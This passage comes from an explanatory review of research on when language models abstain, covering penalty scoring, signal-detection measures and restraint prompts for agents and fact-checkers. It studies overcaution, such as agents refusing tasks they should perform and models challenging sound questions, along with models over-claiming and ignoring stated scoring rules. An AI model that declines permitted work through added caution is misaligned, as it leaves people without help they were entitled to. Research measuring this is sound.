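Other researchers stated penalties in points and found that models' abstention rates barely changed. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 on three sets of questions, ranging from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. The ten models kept answering almost everything. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, so they hadn't become surer of their answers. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made a negligible difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports the same pattern for 11 models, whose abstention rates stayed near zero as the penalty rose from 1 to 100.

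Wang and colleagues also calculated how each model would have scored if a program had applied the correct threshold to the model's stated confidence. The table shows some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. They scaled the scores to allow for the size of the penalty, and always abstaining scores 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied afterwards |
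|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The program improved every model's score, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the models weren't using the confidence they reported. But all ten scores were still below zero, and much of the gain probably came from abstaining more rather than from choosing the right questions to answer. GPT-5-nano did best because its stated confidence was usually far below the threshold, so the program would have made it abstain on nearly everything.

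The study defines regret as the expected score a model loses by departing from the best decision given its own stated confidence. For example, a model that is 70% confident and answers at a penalty of 9 has an expected score of −2, while abstaining would score 0, so its regret is 2 points. But a model that always claimed to be 100% confident and always answered would have no regret, however many errors it made. Qwen3-Next-Think had the lowest regret of the ten models after scaling, but only the sixth-best score.

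Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from the estimate it uses. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, avoided this problem by supplying the probability. He showed 12 versions of small open models their own earlier answers, stated the probability that each answer was correct, gave the scoring rule and asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models did better, with Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and Phi-4 at 0.31. But when these two models had to judge their own answers on the main test, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rates by only about 3 points.

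Moon also separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of offering abstention as a reply. He used the open-rubric wording of Kalai and colleagues, with and without an extra line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention across the 12 versions from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. A tester who added the line and raised the threshold together would have seen a large increase in abstention and could easily have attributed it to the threshold.

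A model that follows the rule can still have a flat abstention rate. If its confidence is below 50% for nearly all its answers, it should abstain on them at all three thresholds. Moon's check of individual questions is stronger evidence that models ignore the rule. Without the extra line, decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions, and 40% for one version, were inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. For example, a model might abstain at one threshold and answer at a higher one. The models generated text without random sampling, so variation between runs probably doesn't explain most of these reversals, although the stated threshold could itself have changed a model's confidence.

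Applying the threshold outside the model ensures that the share of questions answered never rises with the threshold, but the model can still lose points. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, adjusted the probabilities using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers above the threshold. This left answers to 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at 50%. But when he made the adjustment with one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set about less well-known facts, the method did worse at 75% than both the instruction and always abstaining.

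These results are compatible with the rises Kalai and colleagues and Kumaran and colleagues found. The studies used different models, questions and wordings, and Gemma alone went from almost no response to a strong one when the prompt changed. A tester therefore can't assume a model will respond to a stated penalty, or conclude from one prompt that it never will.

### Why confidence is not the same as sufficient evidence

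All the questions in these penalty tests had answers, so the tests measure whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner tested whether that confidence also separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. For each of five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, he sorted SelfAware's questions into three groups: answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions.

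He then trained simple classifiers on the model's answer confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the words in its answer, and on its internal activity just before it answered. The table gives the range of AUROC values across the five models, along with the results of asking the models directly whether they could answer correctly.

| Signal | Right from wrong answers, SelfAware | Answerable from unanswerable, SelfAware | Sound from false assumptions, CREPE |
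|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Internal activity | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Asking the model directly | Not given | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |

Answer confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was a much poorer guide to whether a question could be answered. On Gemma 2 2B, for instance, average standardised confidence was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. A threshold strict enough to block most answers to unanswerable questions would also have blocked many right answers.

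The classifier based on internal activity had the opposite pattern, grouping wrong answers with right ones and separating both from unanswerable questions. Its training labels could have caused this, because they put right and wrong answers in the same group, so Wagner trained it again without any of the wrong answers. It still placed wrong answers much closer to right answers than to unanswerable questions.

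Wagner limits his claim in several ways. The near-perfect SelfAware figures partly reflect vocabulary, as his word-count classifier showed, so the more moderate CREPE figures are a better guide to the internal signal. On SelfAware, asking some models directly recovered much of the information missing from their answer confidence, so the claim there applies only to ordinary answer confidence. The models were small and answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly, leaving few correct answers to study. Unlike Kumaran and colleagues, who altered confidence, he didn't alter the internal signal to see whether abstention changed.

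Using both signals may still help. Wagner set one threshold for answerability and another for confidence, while limiting how many unanswerable questions the model answered and how many wrong answers it gave. On Llama 3.1 8B, the test contained only 16 right answers. This policy kept 12 of them (75%), compared with 5 (31%) for a confidence threshold alone under the same limits. A classifier that combined the two signals into one score kept 13.

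A model's confidence can differ from whether the evidence is sufficient. Given the shortened ferry notice, a model may be almost certain that the ferry arrives at 10:15 because it assumes a crossing time of 35 minutes, which the notice doesn't give. A model that is weak at arithmetic may be unsure of the same answer even with the full notice, which contains everything it needs.

A model's confidence can be accurate even when the evidence is insufficient. Suppose the question is "Does the ferry arrive before 10:30?" and four in five crossings from that port take less than 50 minutes. The shortened notice doesn't establish the answer, but "yes" is 80% likely to be right. At penalties of 1 and 3, the scoring rule rewards answering "yes", while a test of sufficient evidence would count it as over-claiming. Questions with many possible answers mostly avoid this conflict because no single guess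 is likely to be right.

With such questions, a tester can run the penalty test on matched pairs. The table shows what a model with accurate confidence should do.

| Question | Accurate confidence | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient evidence, easy to use | 98% | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Sufficient evidence, hard to use | 80% | Answer | Answer | Abstain |
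| Insufficient evidence, many possible answers | 10% | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |

Only the middle row should change with the penalty. If a model answers the insufficient versions at a penalty of 1 and abstains from them at 9, it is responding to the penalty, but its confidence was too high when the fact was missing. If it abstains from all three kinds of question at a penalty of 9, the higher penalty has made it more cautious but no better at recognising which notices lack the answer.

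## Telling better judgement from added caution after a change

Like a stated penalty, a rewritten prompt, a new version or further training can change how often a model abstains. Suppose a model abstains on 50% of questions with insufficient evidence and 10% of those with sufficient evidence. After one of these changes, its hit rate rises to 80%. The table shows three things that could have happened.

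| False-alarm rate after the change | d' (1.28 before) | c (0.64 before) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | Better judgement |
| 33% | 1.28 | −0.20 | Added caution only |
| 55% | 0.72 | −0.48 | Added caution and worse judgement |

The hit rate is 80% in every row, so a rise in hits proves nothing until the tester also knows the false-alarm rate.

In the first row, c also falls, although the model is no more likely to abstain when the evidence is sufficient. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which shifts when the curves move further apart. A lower c after a change therefore indicates added caution only if false alarms have also risen.

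### Running the comparison

A before-and-after test has six steps:

1. Run both versions of every question under the old condition and the new one, over the same period, with the same provider, software and judge.
2. Run the old condition again, to see how many responses change by chance.
3. Calculate d' and c for each condition. To get an interval for each change, resample whole pairs and keep both conditions together.
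4. List the sufficient versions that the model answered before and declined afterwards. Check how good those earlier answers were, and compare them with the answers that the model kept.
5. Count the over-claims that disappeared and set them against the good answers that the model withdrew.
6. If anyone tuned the change on these questions, repeat the test on new ones.

The fourth step matters because some false alarms do more harm than others. Withdrawing a wrong answer loses nothing useful, even if the evidence was sufficient. If a change taught the model to abstain when it is uncertain, most of the withdrawn answers should have been poor. If the change only made the model more cautious in general, the withdrawn answers should have been about as good as the ones it kept.

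### Two restraint prompts for agents

The fullest published comparison is in *AgentAbstain*, which added one of two clauses to the system prompt (the standing instructions) of every task. The mild clause, a single sentence, let the agent ask or decline if it lacked the information or tools to do the task correctly, or if an important detail was unclear.

The strong clause was a policy that required the agent to check that the request was unambiguous, consistent and achievable, and that no tool result contradicted it. If any check failed, the agent had to refuse or ask. The policy also forbade the agent to guess missing details, swap one required tool for another or present unverified results as complete.

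| Model | Clause | Correct abstention | False alarms | d' | c | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 79.0% | 18.8% | 1.73 | 0.01 | 59.1% |
| | Mild | 87.7% | 29.1% | 1.79 | −0.34 | 55.5% |
| | Strong | 92.9% | 40.7% | 1.77 | −0.65 | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 44.0% | 5.4% | 1.49 | 0.85 | 40.1% |
| | Mild | 65.5% | 9.9% | 1.72 | 0.42 | 55.6% |
| | Strong | 75.1% | 11.5% | 1.90 | 0.24 | 62.9% |
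| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 43.0% | 7.6% | 1.32 | 0.76 | 36.9% |
| | Mild | 58.4% | 14.5% | 1.35 | 0.38 | 47.8% |
| | Strong | 67.0% | 9.5% | 1.80 | 0.40 | 58.2% |

With the strong clause, Opus correctly abstained on 92.9% of the tasks it should have declined, but its false-alarm rate more than doubled and d' hardly changed. It correctly declined about 14 more of every 100 tasks it should have declined, and wrongly declined about 22 more of every 100 it should have acted on. If the two kinds of task were equally common, the change would be worthwhile only if a wrong action were at least 1.6 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. If one task in ten called for abstention, a wrong action would have to be about 14 times as bad.

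Paired accuracy can't distinguish better judgement from added caution either. The mild clause raised DeepSeek's paired accuracy by 11 points while d' stayed almost the same (1.32 and 1.35). DeepSeek had been very reluctant to abstain, so more caution brought its criterion closer to neutral and it got more pairs right. Opus was already neutral, so more caution lowered its paired accuracy. A developer who looked only at paired accuracy would have concluded that the clause improved DeepSeek's judgement and damaged Opus's, when it had probably done neither.

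The strong clause seems to have improved the judgement of Gemini and DeepSeek. The clearest sign is that when DeepSeek was given the strong clause instead of the mild one, its correct abstention rate rose from 58.4% to 67.0% and its false alarm rate fell from 14.5% to 9.5%, whereas more caution alone would have raised both rates.

The size of the gain is less certain. If the strong-clause runs were as variable as the baseline runs and their errors were independent, the 95% interval for Gemini's rise in d' would run from about 0 to 0.8, and for DeepSeek's from about 0.1 to 0.85. The baselines also came from earlier runs, and Opus's used a different provider. In a separate stability check, two repeat runs of Gemini 3 Flash scored 44.0% and 46.4% in paired accuracy, so some of its 23-point gain over the 40.1% baseline may not come from the clause.

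The researchers knew the benchmark's categories when they wrote the strong clause, and it lists most of the problems the benchmark contains. That is legitimate if a deployer knows which problems to expect. To find out whether the agents became better at noticing problems in general, a tester could write a clause that names half the categories and measure d' on the other half.

### New versions of a model

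The same calculation applies to a new version, even though it changes many things at once. The hit and false-alarm rates below follow from the d' and c that *AgentAbstain* reports.

| Change | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro | 56% → 46% | 13% → 8% | 1.27 → 1.32 | 0.49 → 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to 3.1 Pro | 46% → 68% | 5% → 6% | 1.49 → 2.06 | 0.85 → 0.56 |
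| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 71% → 66% | 21% → 9% | 1.37 → 1.78 | 0.13 → 0.47 |

DeepSeek's change was almost entirely a shift in criterion. The researchers suggest that training which rewards action could produce this pattern, although they have no direct evidence about how DeepSeek trained the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had many more hits and nearly the same false-alarm rate, which is close to the first row of the opening table. Part of the difference may come from size rather than generation, because the comparison model, Flash, belongs to Google's lighter line.

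GPT-5.5, by contrast, shows that judgement can improve even when the hit rate falls. Its hit rate fell by about five points, but its false-alarm rate fell by more than half, so d' rose by 0.41. Assuming independent errors, the interval for that rise runs from about 0.1 to 0.75.

### Which answers the new abstentions replaced

In October 2026, Sinha and McDonald carried out the fourth and fifth steps on 13 models for *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*. Their test set, RadQA, has 614 questions about 104 radiology reports. Physicians wrote the questions without seeing the reports, so 154 of the questions have no answer in the report. The models had to copy the answer from the report or mark the question as unanswerable.

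The researchers tested each model with no worked examples, then with one, two and three. The first two examples had answers. The question in the third was about gallbladder stones, but the report described a stone in the bile duct of a patient who no longer had a gallbladder.

Adding the third example raised the average hit rate from 82.9% to 85.7% and the average false-alarm rate from 10.5% to 14.2%. Those averages give a d' of about 2.20 before and 2.14 after, while c falls from 0.15 to 0, which is the pattern of added caution.

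Sinha and McDonald also scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how far its words overlapped with the reference answer. This score, which they call F1, measures the quality of the copied text, not abstention. They split the change in a model's average score into two parts. One part comes from answerable questions that the model answered both times, and the other from questions where it switched between answering and abstaining. The average score fell by 0.0126, but the first part contributed +0.0001, so the example changed when the models answered and barely changed the quality of their answers.

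On the answerable questions, the 13 models together made 272 new abstentions. The answers they withdrew had an average score of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the answers they kept, and 76% of the withdrawn answers scored at least 0.5. After allowing for differences between models, the gap was 0.035, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.084. The models therefore showed no detectable tendency to withdraw their poorer answers, although a modest one remains possible.

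The method can detect a strong tendency to decline questions that a model had answered poorly. When the researchers added the two answerable examples, one small model, Ministral 3 14B, declined 22 questions it had previously answered. Its earlier answers to those questions averaged a score of 0.08, compared with 0.68 for the answers it kept.

Along with the 272 abstentions, the third example removed 73 over-claims and added 18. The models lost about three good answers for each over-claim removed, partly because the test has three answerable questions for every unanswerable one. With equal numbers, the ratio would have been about one to one. Llama 4 Scout alone accounted for 34 of the net 55 over-claims avoided.

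The study tested only one unanswerable example, always in third place, so it can't separate the effect of the example being unanswerable from the effect of adding a third example. Adding the second example, which had an answer, also produced 96 new abstentions. Some of the 272 may therefore have come from changing the prompt in any way. No radiologist checked the answers, and a word-overlap score of 0.5 doesn't guarantee that an answer is clinically right.

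For comparison, Sinha and McDonald tried a gate that kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered. Without any worked examples, it cut over-claiming by 4.0 points and raised false alarms by only 1.0, a much better trade-off. The gate could use the other models' decisions, which the single model lacked, but it needed 13 model calls for each question.

### A prompt that challenged sound questions

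Wagner tested a narrower prompt on the Reddit questions from CREPE, telling Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption in a question instead of answering it. With the ordinary prompt, the model had never challenged a question. With the new one, it challenged 74% of the 120 questions that rested on a false assumption, but also 57% of the 120 sound ones. In one reply, it objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the questions with false assumptions and 78% of the sound ones, so the instruction did not lead it to distinguish between them.

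Llama's rates give a d' of about 0.47, up from zero when the model challenged nothing. The prompt probably exposed a weak ability that the model already had, rather than improving its judgement. When Wagner asked Llama directly whether a question's assumptions were sound, its replies separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.65, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.54.

He then used a classifier trained on the model's internal activity to choose which questions got the new prompt. When the classifier selected 35% of the questions, Llama challenged 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions, which gives a d' of about 0.88. Selecting the same share at random gave 26% and 20%. Llama made fewer challenges in total with the classifier, but a larger share of them were directed at false assumptions.

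A challenge can be wrong even when the question does contain a false assumption. With the new prompt applied to every question, Llama made an explicit challenge that an automated check matched to the known correction on only 39% of the questions with false assumptions. The check misses some paraphrases, so the true share may be higher.

### Moving the criterion on purpose

The changes described so far made models abstain more. Dong and colleagues instead tried to make models act more readily without changing how well they recognised when to act. In their results, a positive criterion means the model is reluctant to act.

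They first used activation steering on five models, with a pattern taken from each model's own "Yes" and "No" replies to FLIPACT's questions, and measured the effect on a tool-use benchmark. Steering raised the share of cases in which Mistral-Small-24B called the tool from 37% to 55%, lowered its c from 0.39 to −0.13, and reduced its accuracy by 3.2 points. d' stayed nearly constant partly because the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept it within 25% of its original value.

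The second experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers trained four models to reproduce the replies of their own steered copies (distillation), then tested them, without steering, on situations and tools they hadn't trained on. Separately, they trained the same models on the correct answers. In the table, τ is FLIPACT's criterion and a is its measure of discrimination.

| Model | τ: before → distilled | a: before → distilled → trained on answers | Accuracy: before → distilled → trained on answers |
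|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.33 → −2.11 | 0.47 → 0.55 → 1.09 | 60% → 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.88 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 0.73 → 1.22 | 65% → 70% → 83% |
| gemma-3-12b | 2.17 → 0.30 | 0.36 → 0.35 → 1.56 | 59% → 61% → 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.47 → 0.19 | 0.59 → 0.42 → 1.16 | 59% → 62% → 79% |

Distillation moved the criterion a long way, although the shift fell just short of significance for gemma. No model's discrimination changed significantly. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.12 supported "no meaningful change" in discrimination for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma but was inconclusive for the other two models, so Mistral's fall of 0.17 could be real. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a random pattern of the same strength, and the criterion moved at most a fifth as far.

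Accuracy rose after distillation even though discrimination hadn't improved, because all four models had started too reluctant to act. On other benchmarks, two models gained up to six points where they had started reluctant. Where a model had started too ready to act, accuracy usually stayed about the same or fell by up to four points, though in one case it fell by about ten. Correcting a badly placed criterion is therefore worth doing, but the higher score it can produce is not evidence of better judgement.

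Training on the correct answers improved discrimination on FLIPACT, but the gain didn't carry over to the other benchmarks, where the changes varied in direction and were no larger than those from training on shuffled answers. But the criterion shifted in all 23 combinations of model and outside benchmark that the researchers scored. A change can therefore teach a model the distinctions in one test while altering its caution on other tests too, so the last step of the procedure uses new questions.

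### The same pattern in safety refusals

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026) tested 13 models on refusals made for safety rather than for lack of evidence. The researchers wrote prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing harmful requests, and stated each one vaguely, explicitly, or explicitly with a rule for uncertain cases.

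Clearer prompts made the models more likely to refuse. The average criterion, c, fell from 0.506 with vague wording to 0.363 with the fullest wording, while sensitivity, d', did not change significantly (2.36 to 2.41). For a model with those average values, refusals of unsafe requests would rise from about 75% to 80%, and refusals of safe ones from about 5% to 6%. Because the added caution causes so few extra refusals of safe requests, a change in criterion alone may still be worthwhile.

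The prompt's priority did affect d' slightly. It averaged 2.46 with prompts that favoured answering and 2.28 with prompts that favoured asking for clarification. The difference may come from the scoring, which counts a clarifying question as not refusing. A prompt that led the model to ask a question instead of refusing would lower the hit rate even if the model had recognised the danger. The results also come mainly from ten open-weight models that received 850 requests each. The three leading commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30.

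### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* reports that training a model to reason at length makes it abstain less often when it should. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. It compares two reasoning models with the models they were trained from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. These are good before-and-after comparisons because each pair shares the same architecture and early training. Recall (the hit rate) fell by 24% on average.

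Recall could fall because the model discriminates less well or because it is more reluctant to abstain. The researchers focus on recall because precision was generally high across models, and they report that F1 fell too. We can't tell which explanation is right from either the high precision or the fall in F1. Suppose, for example, that a model should abstain on half the questions in a test, and that before training its recall is 60% and its precision is 90%. Recall then falls by 24%, to 45.6%.

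| | Recall | Precision | False alarms | F1 | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 90% | 6.7% | 0.72 | 1.75 |
| After, same precision | 45.6% | 90% | 5.1% | 0.61 | 1.53 |
| After, higher precision | 45.6% | 94% | 2.9% | 0.61 | 1.78 |

The last two rows have the same F1 and differ by four points in precision, but discrimination gets worse in one and stays about the same in the other. "Generally high" precision rules out indiscriminate abstention on a balanced test, since a model that abstained at random would have a precision of about 50%, but it doesn't show whether reasoning training damaged the model's judgement. That requires the false-alarm rate before and after training, calculated separately for each dataset because the mix of questions affects precision.

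The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a definite answer anyway. Counting that doubt as abstention raised recall, which could mean that the models noticed the evidence was insufficient and were reluctant to abstain. But it also lowered precision, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to stop and question itself. Some of the doubt must therefore have appeared on questions that had answers, so it is weaker evidence of good judgement than the higher recall suggests.

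A system prompt describing when to abstain had the opposite effect to reasoning training. It raised recall without a significant loss of precision. If precision stayed the same, the prompt improved discrimination somewhat, as moving from the table's second row to its first suggests. But if precision fell slightly, by too little to reach significance, added caution alone could explain the whole rise in recall.

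Both reasoning models date from early 2025, so the 24% figure applies only to two old training recipes. The benchmark also includes checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Recall mostly rose through the first two stages and fell after the last, which rewarded correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. Testers could run matched pairs on such checkpoints to see which stages changed d' and which changed only c.

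## Tests in which "not enough evidence" is one of the verdicts

In some tasks, abstaining is one of the listed verdicts. A fact-checking model, for instance, has to decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. If the claim is "The morning ferry reaches Orrane before 10:30," the full notice, which gives a 35-minute crossing, supports it. A notice giving 55 minutes would refute it, and one with no crossing time would be insufficient.

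With three verdicts, the table of four outcomes grows to nine cells:

| Right verdict | Model rules "supported" | Model rules "refuted" | Model rules "not enough evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Correct | Wrong definite verdict | False alarm |
| Refuted | Wrong definite verdict | Correct | False alarm |
| Not enough evidence | Over-claim | Over-claim | Hit |

Overall accuracy adds up the correct verdicts and the hits and treats every other cell as the same error. Suppose three models each judge 300 claims, 100 for each verdict:

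| Model | Over-claims | False alarms | Wrong definite verdicts | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Q | 0 | 60 | 0 | 80% | 100% | 30% |
| R | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80% | 100% | 0% |

P gives definite verdicts on claims that the evidence leaves open, and Q abstains on claims it could have settled. R abstains perfectly but often mistakes supporting evidence for refuting evidence, or the reverse, so more caution wouldn't help it. The shift, d' and c can still be used if the two definite verdicts are counted together as answering, but they can't detect R's problem, so a tester should publish all nine cells.

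### Tests with a lopsided mix of verdicts

AVeriTeC, a widely used set of real claims that professional fact-checkers have examined, has a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) prepared 1,000 new claims for a competition described in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. Of these claims, 71.9% were refuted, 22.2% were supported, 4.2% lacked enough evidence and 1.7% had conflicting evidence. A system that always answered "refuted" would be right 71.9% of the time, and one that never used the last two verdicts would lose at most 5.9 points of accuracy.

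The winning system scored 33.17% on the competition's main measure, which counts a verdict only if the system also retrieved adequate evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports that no system scored above 0.1 on the insufficient and conflicting classes. Those classes had only about 42 and 17 claims, and the rules limited teams to models that fit on one graphics card, so the result is weak evidence about large current models. It does show that a system could win the competition while scoring very low on the claims that call for abstention.

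The opposite imbalance seems to have affected *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), a study of scientific claims. Language models split each claim into conditions, which a separate model checked against the evidence. The verdict was "refuted" if the evidence contradicted any essential condition, "supported" if it supported all of them, and "not enough information" otherwise. Accuracy on the SciFact set of claims was between 39.5% and 40.5%, whichever of six language models split the claims.

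When Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the checking, the system always ruled "not enough information" and scored 100%, a result they call illusory. When they made it give a definite verdict every time, it scored 0%. Both results would be expected if every SciFact claim in the test were labelled "not enough information". The published F1 scores also fit this explanation, because with only that label present, 39.5% accuracy gives an F1 of 0.566 for that class and 0 for the other two, which averages to the published 0.189. If every claim did have that label, the 39.5% is the rate at which the system correctly abstained, and the test can't measure how often it would abstain when there is enough evidence for a verdict.

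Their system could also withhold any verdict, including "not enough information", when its confidence was low. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", withholding the least confident 20% of verdicts didn't lower the error rate for any of the six models. The researchers report improvements when the system withholds more verdicts.

### Abstentions that the model didn't choose

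A fact-checking system often has other parts besides the language model. Pavlíček and colleagues followed 293 claims, 193 based on Wikipedia and 100 from AVeriTeC, through a system built on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one condition, the system searched only small collections of passages that human annotators had selected, so it nearly always found the evidence.

The model, acting as judge, read up to eight passages. It returned a verdict and marked each passage as supporting or refuting the claim. A program then changed the verdict to "not enough information" if it broke any of a set of rules.

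The system abstained on 34 claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted, and the judge had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge abstained on 15 of the 33. On the other 18 it gave another verdict, which a rule replaced with an abstention. Ten of those 18 verdicts had been right.

One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, and it marked the key passage as refuting, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no supporting passage, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information". Anyone who saw only the final output would have thought the model was being cautious, when it had contradicted itself.

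The table shows what the rules did across all 293 claims.

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Right verdicts lost | Right abstentions gained | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict must match the passage marks | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Claims about what someone said need evidence of who said it | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| A "conflicting" verdict must match passages on both sides | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

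The rule about reported speech caused most of the harm. Any verb on a fixed list triggered it, and the program reviewed the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because it mistook the noun "states" for a verb. On AVeriTeC, the rules together cut the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100, just below the 66 that a system would get by always ruling "refuted".

Training the model to abstain less wouldn't fix a faulty rule, so a tester should save each verdict before and after the rules are applied and calculate the hit and false-alarm rates for both. The split between the model's own abstentions and those caused by the rules also varies between models. When ten judges read identical packets of passages, they produced 476 abstentions on claims labelled supported or refuted. The judges themselves made 391 of these, and the rules caused the other 85. The researchers didn't check whether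 the packets were complete, so some of the 391 may have been justified.

Some of the first judge's 15 abstentions are defensible, even though the evidence was complete. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the annotators took this to refute the claim that it is a horror film, although a film can be both. In four other cases, the evidence showed that a claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site, and the judge didn't accept that as proof that the claim was false. A tester should decide which inferences are allowed, and state them in the prompt, before counting such abstentions as false alarms.

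In the same study, the system's accuracy on Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information" depended heavily on which documents it searched. With the small collections, it was correct on 49 of the 65 claims, but for 39 of the 65 the collection held nothing on the claim's subject. When it searched all of Wikipedia instead, it found pages on the right subject and was correct on only 14. Nearly all its errors were definite verdicts. In both conditions, it was correct on 101 of the 128 claims that did have evidence.

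That drop fits the earlier finding that near misses are much harder to reject than irrelevant text. But the researchers didn't check whether Wikipedia supported the new verdicts, so some of those verdicts may be right and the labels wrong.

### Withholding the evidence from a fixed set of claims

Another study from November 2026, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues), removed the search step. It used 300 AVeriTeC claims: 105 supported, 105 refuted, 45 without enough evidence and 45 with conflicting evidence. Each claim had two packets of the same size, usually eight passages. One contained the annotators' evidence mixed with passages written for other claims on related topics, and the other contained only passages written for other claims.

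Two Qwen models judged both packets. The table gives their published counts and the measures that follow from them.

| | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| "Not enough information", evidence included | 93 of 300 | 151 of 300 |
| "Not enough information", evidence withheld | 257 of 300 | 279 of 300 |
| Shift (points) | 55 | 43 |
| d' | 1.56 | 1.47 |
| c | −0.28 | −0.74 |
| Correct verdicts, evidence included | 186 | 156 |

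The two models have almost the same d' and differ mainly in criterion. The larger model gave fewer definite verdicts without the evidence, 21 against 43, mostly because it was more inclined to abstain in general, and it also abstained far more often when the evidence was there. The researchers reach a similar conclusion without these measures, writing that the models "moved along one scale from deciding often to deciding rarely". The 45 claims that lacked enough evidence even in the fuller packet lower both shifts somewhat.

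One case illustrates the larger model's caution. A claim named two men who threw bacon at a mosque and said they went to jail for eight months. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B model ruled "supported", as the annotators had, while the 27B model ruled that there was not enough information because the names were missing. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger model was following it more literally. The researchers had also developed the prompt with the 9B model and switched off extended reasoning, so the comparison isn't evidence that larger models are generally more cautious.

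The models were often right when they gave a definite verdict without the evidence. Their verdicts matched the annotators' label for 27 of the smaller model's 43 claims (63%) and 17 of the larger model's 21 (81%). Picking "supported" or "refuted" at random would match about 35% of the time in this sample.

A likely reason is that the models had learned the verdicts in training, since the claims come from a part of AVeriTeC that ends in August 2020 and fact-checkers had published their findings on them. The passages written for other claims may also sometimes have contained relevant evidence. For both reasons, Pavlíček and colleagues don't treat the 43 and 21 verdicts as an exact count of errors.

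A correct verdict in this condition therefore doesn't show that the model read the evidence well. The tester can check whether the model is answering from memory by asking about each claim with no passages. If the model gives the same definite verdict, it is probably relying on memory. If it gives a definite verdict only when it sees the unrelated passages, it has probably misread one of them.

### Judging another model's findings

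Models also judge other models' output using the same three verdicts: the source supports an answer, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a procedure of this kind in which two models quoted passages for or against a claim. An auditor model then judged what each quotation established, without being told which side it was meant to help. A program gave a definite verdict if the auditor's reading agreed with the proposed one and no rule blocked it. Otherwise, the program abstained.

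An auditor that abstained more often made the whole procedure abstain more often. With the 9B model proposing quotations, a 9B auditor accepted 106 supporting findings and a 27B auditor accepted 68. The resulting verdicts were right 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. When the evidence was withheld, the procedure still gave definite verdicts on 38 claims with the 9B auditor and 25 with the 27B auditor.

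One of those claims was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about an unrelated news story mentioned a prank website called React 365, and the 9B auditor accepted this as refuting the claim. The program then issued the verdict "refuted" with a genuine quotation attached, because it checked that the quotation existed but not that it concerned the claim.

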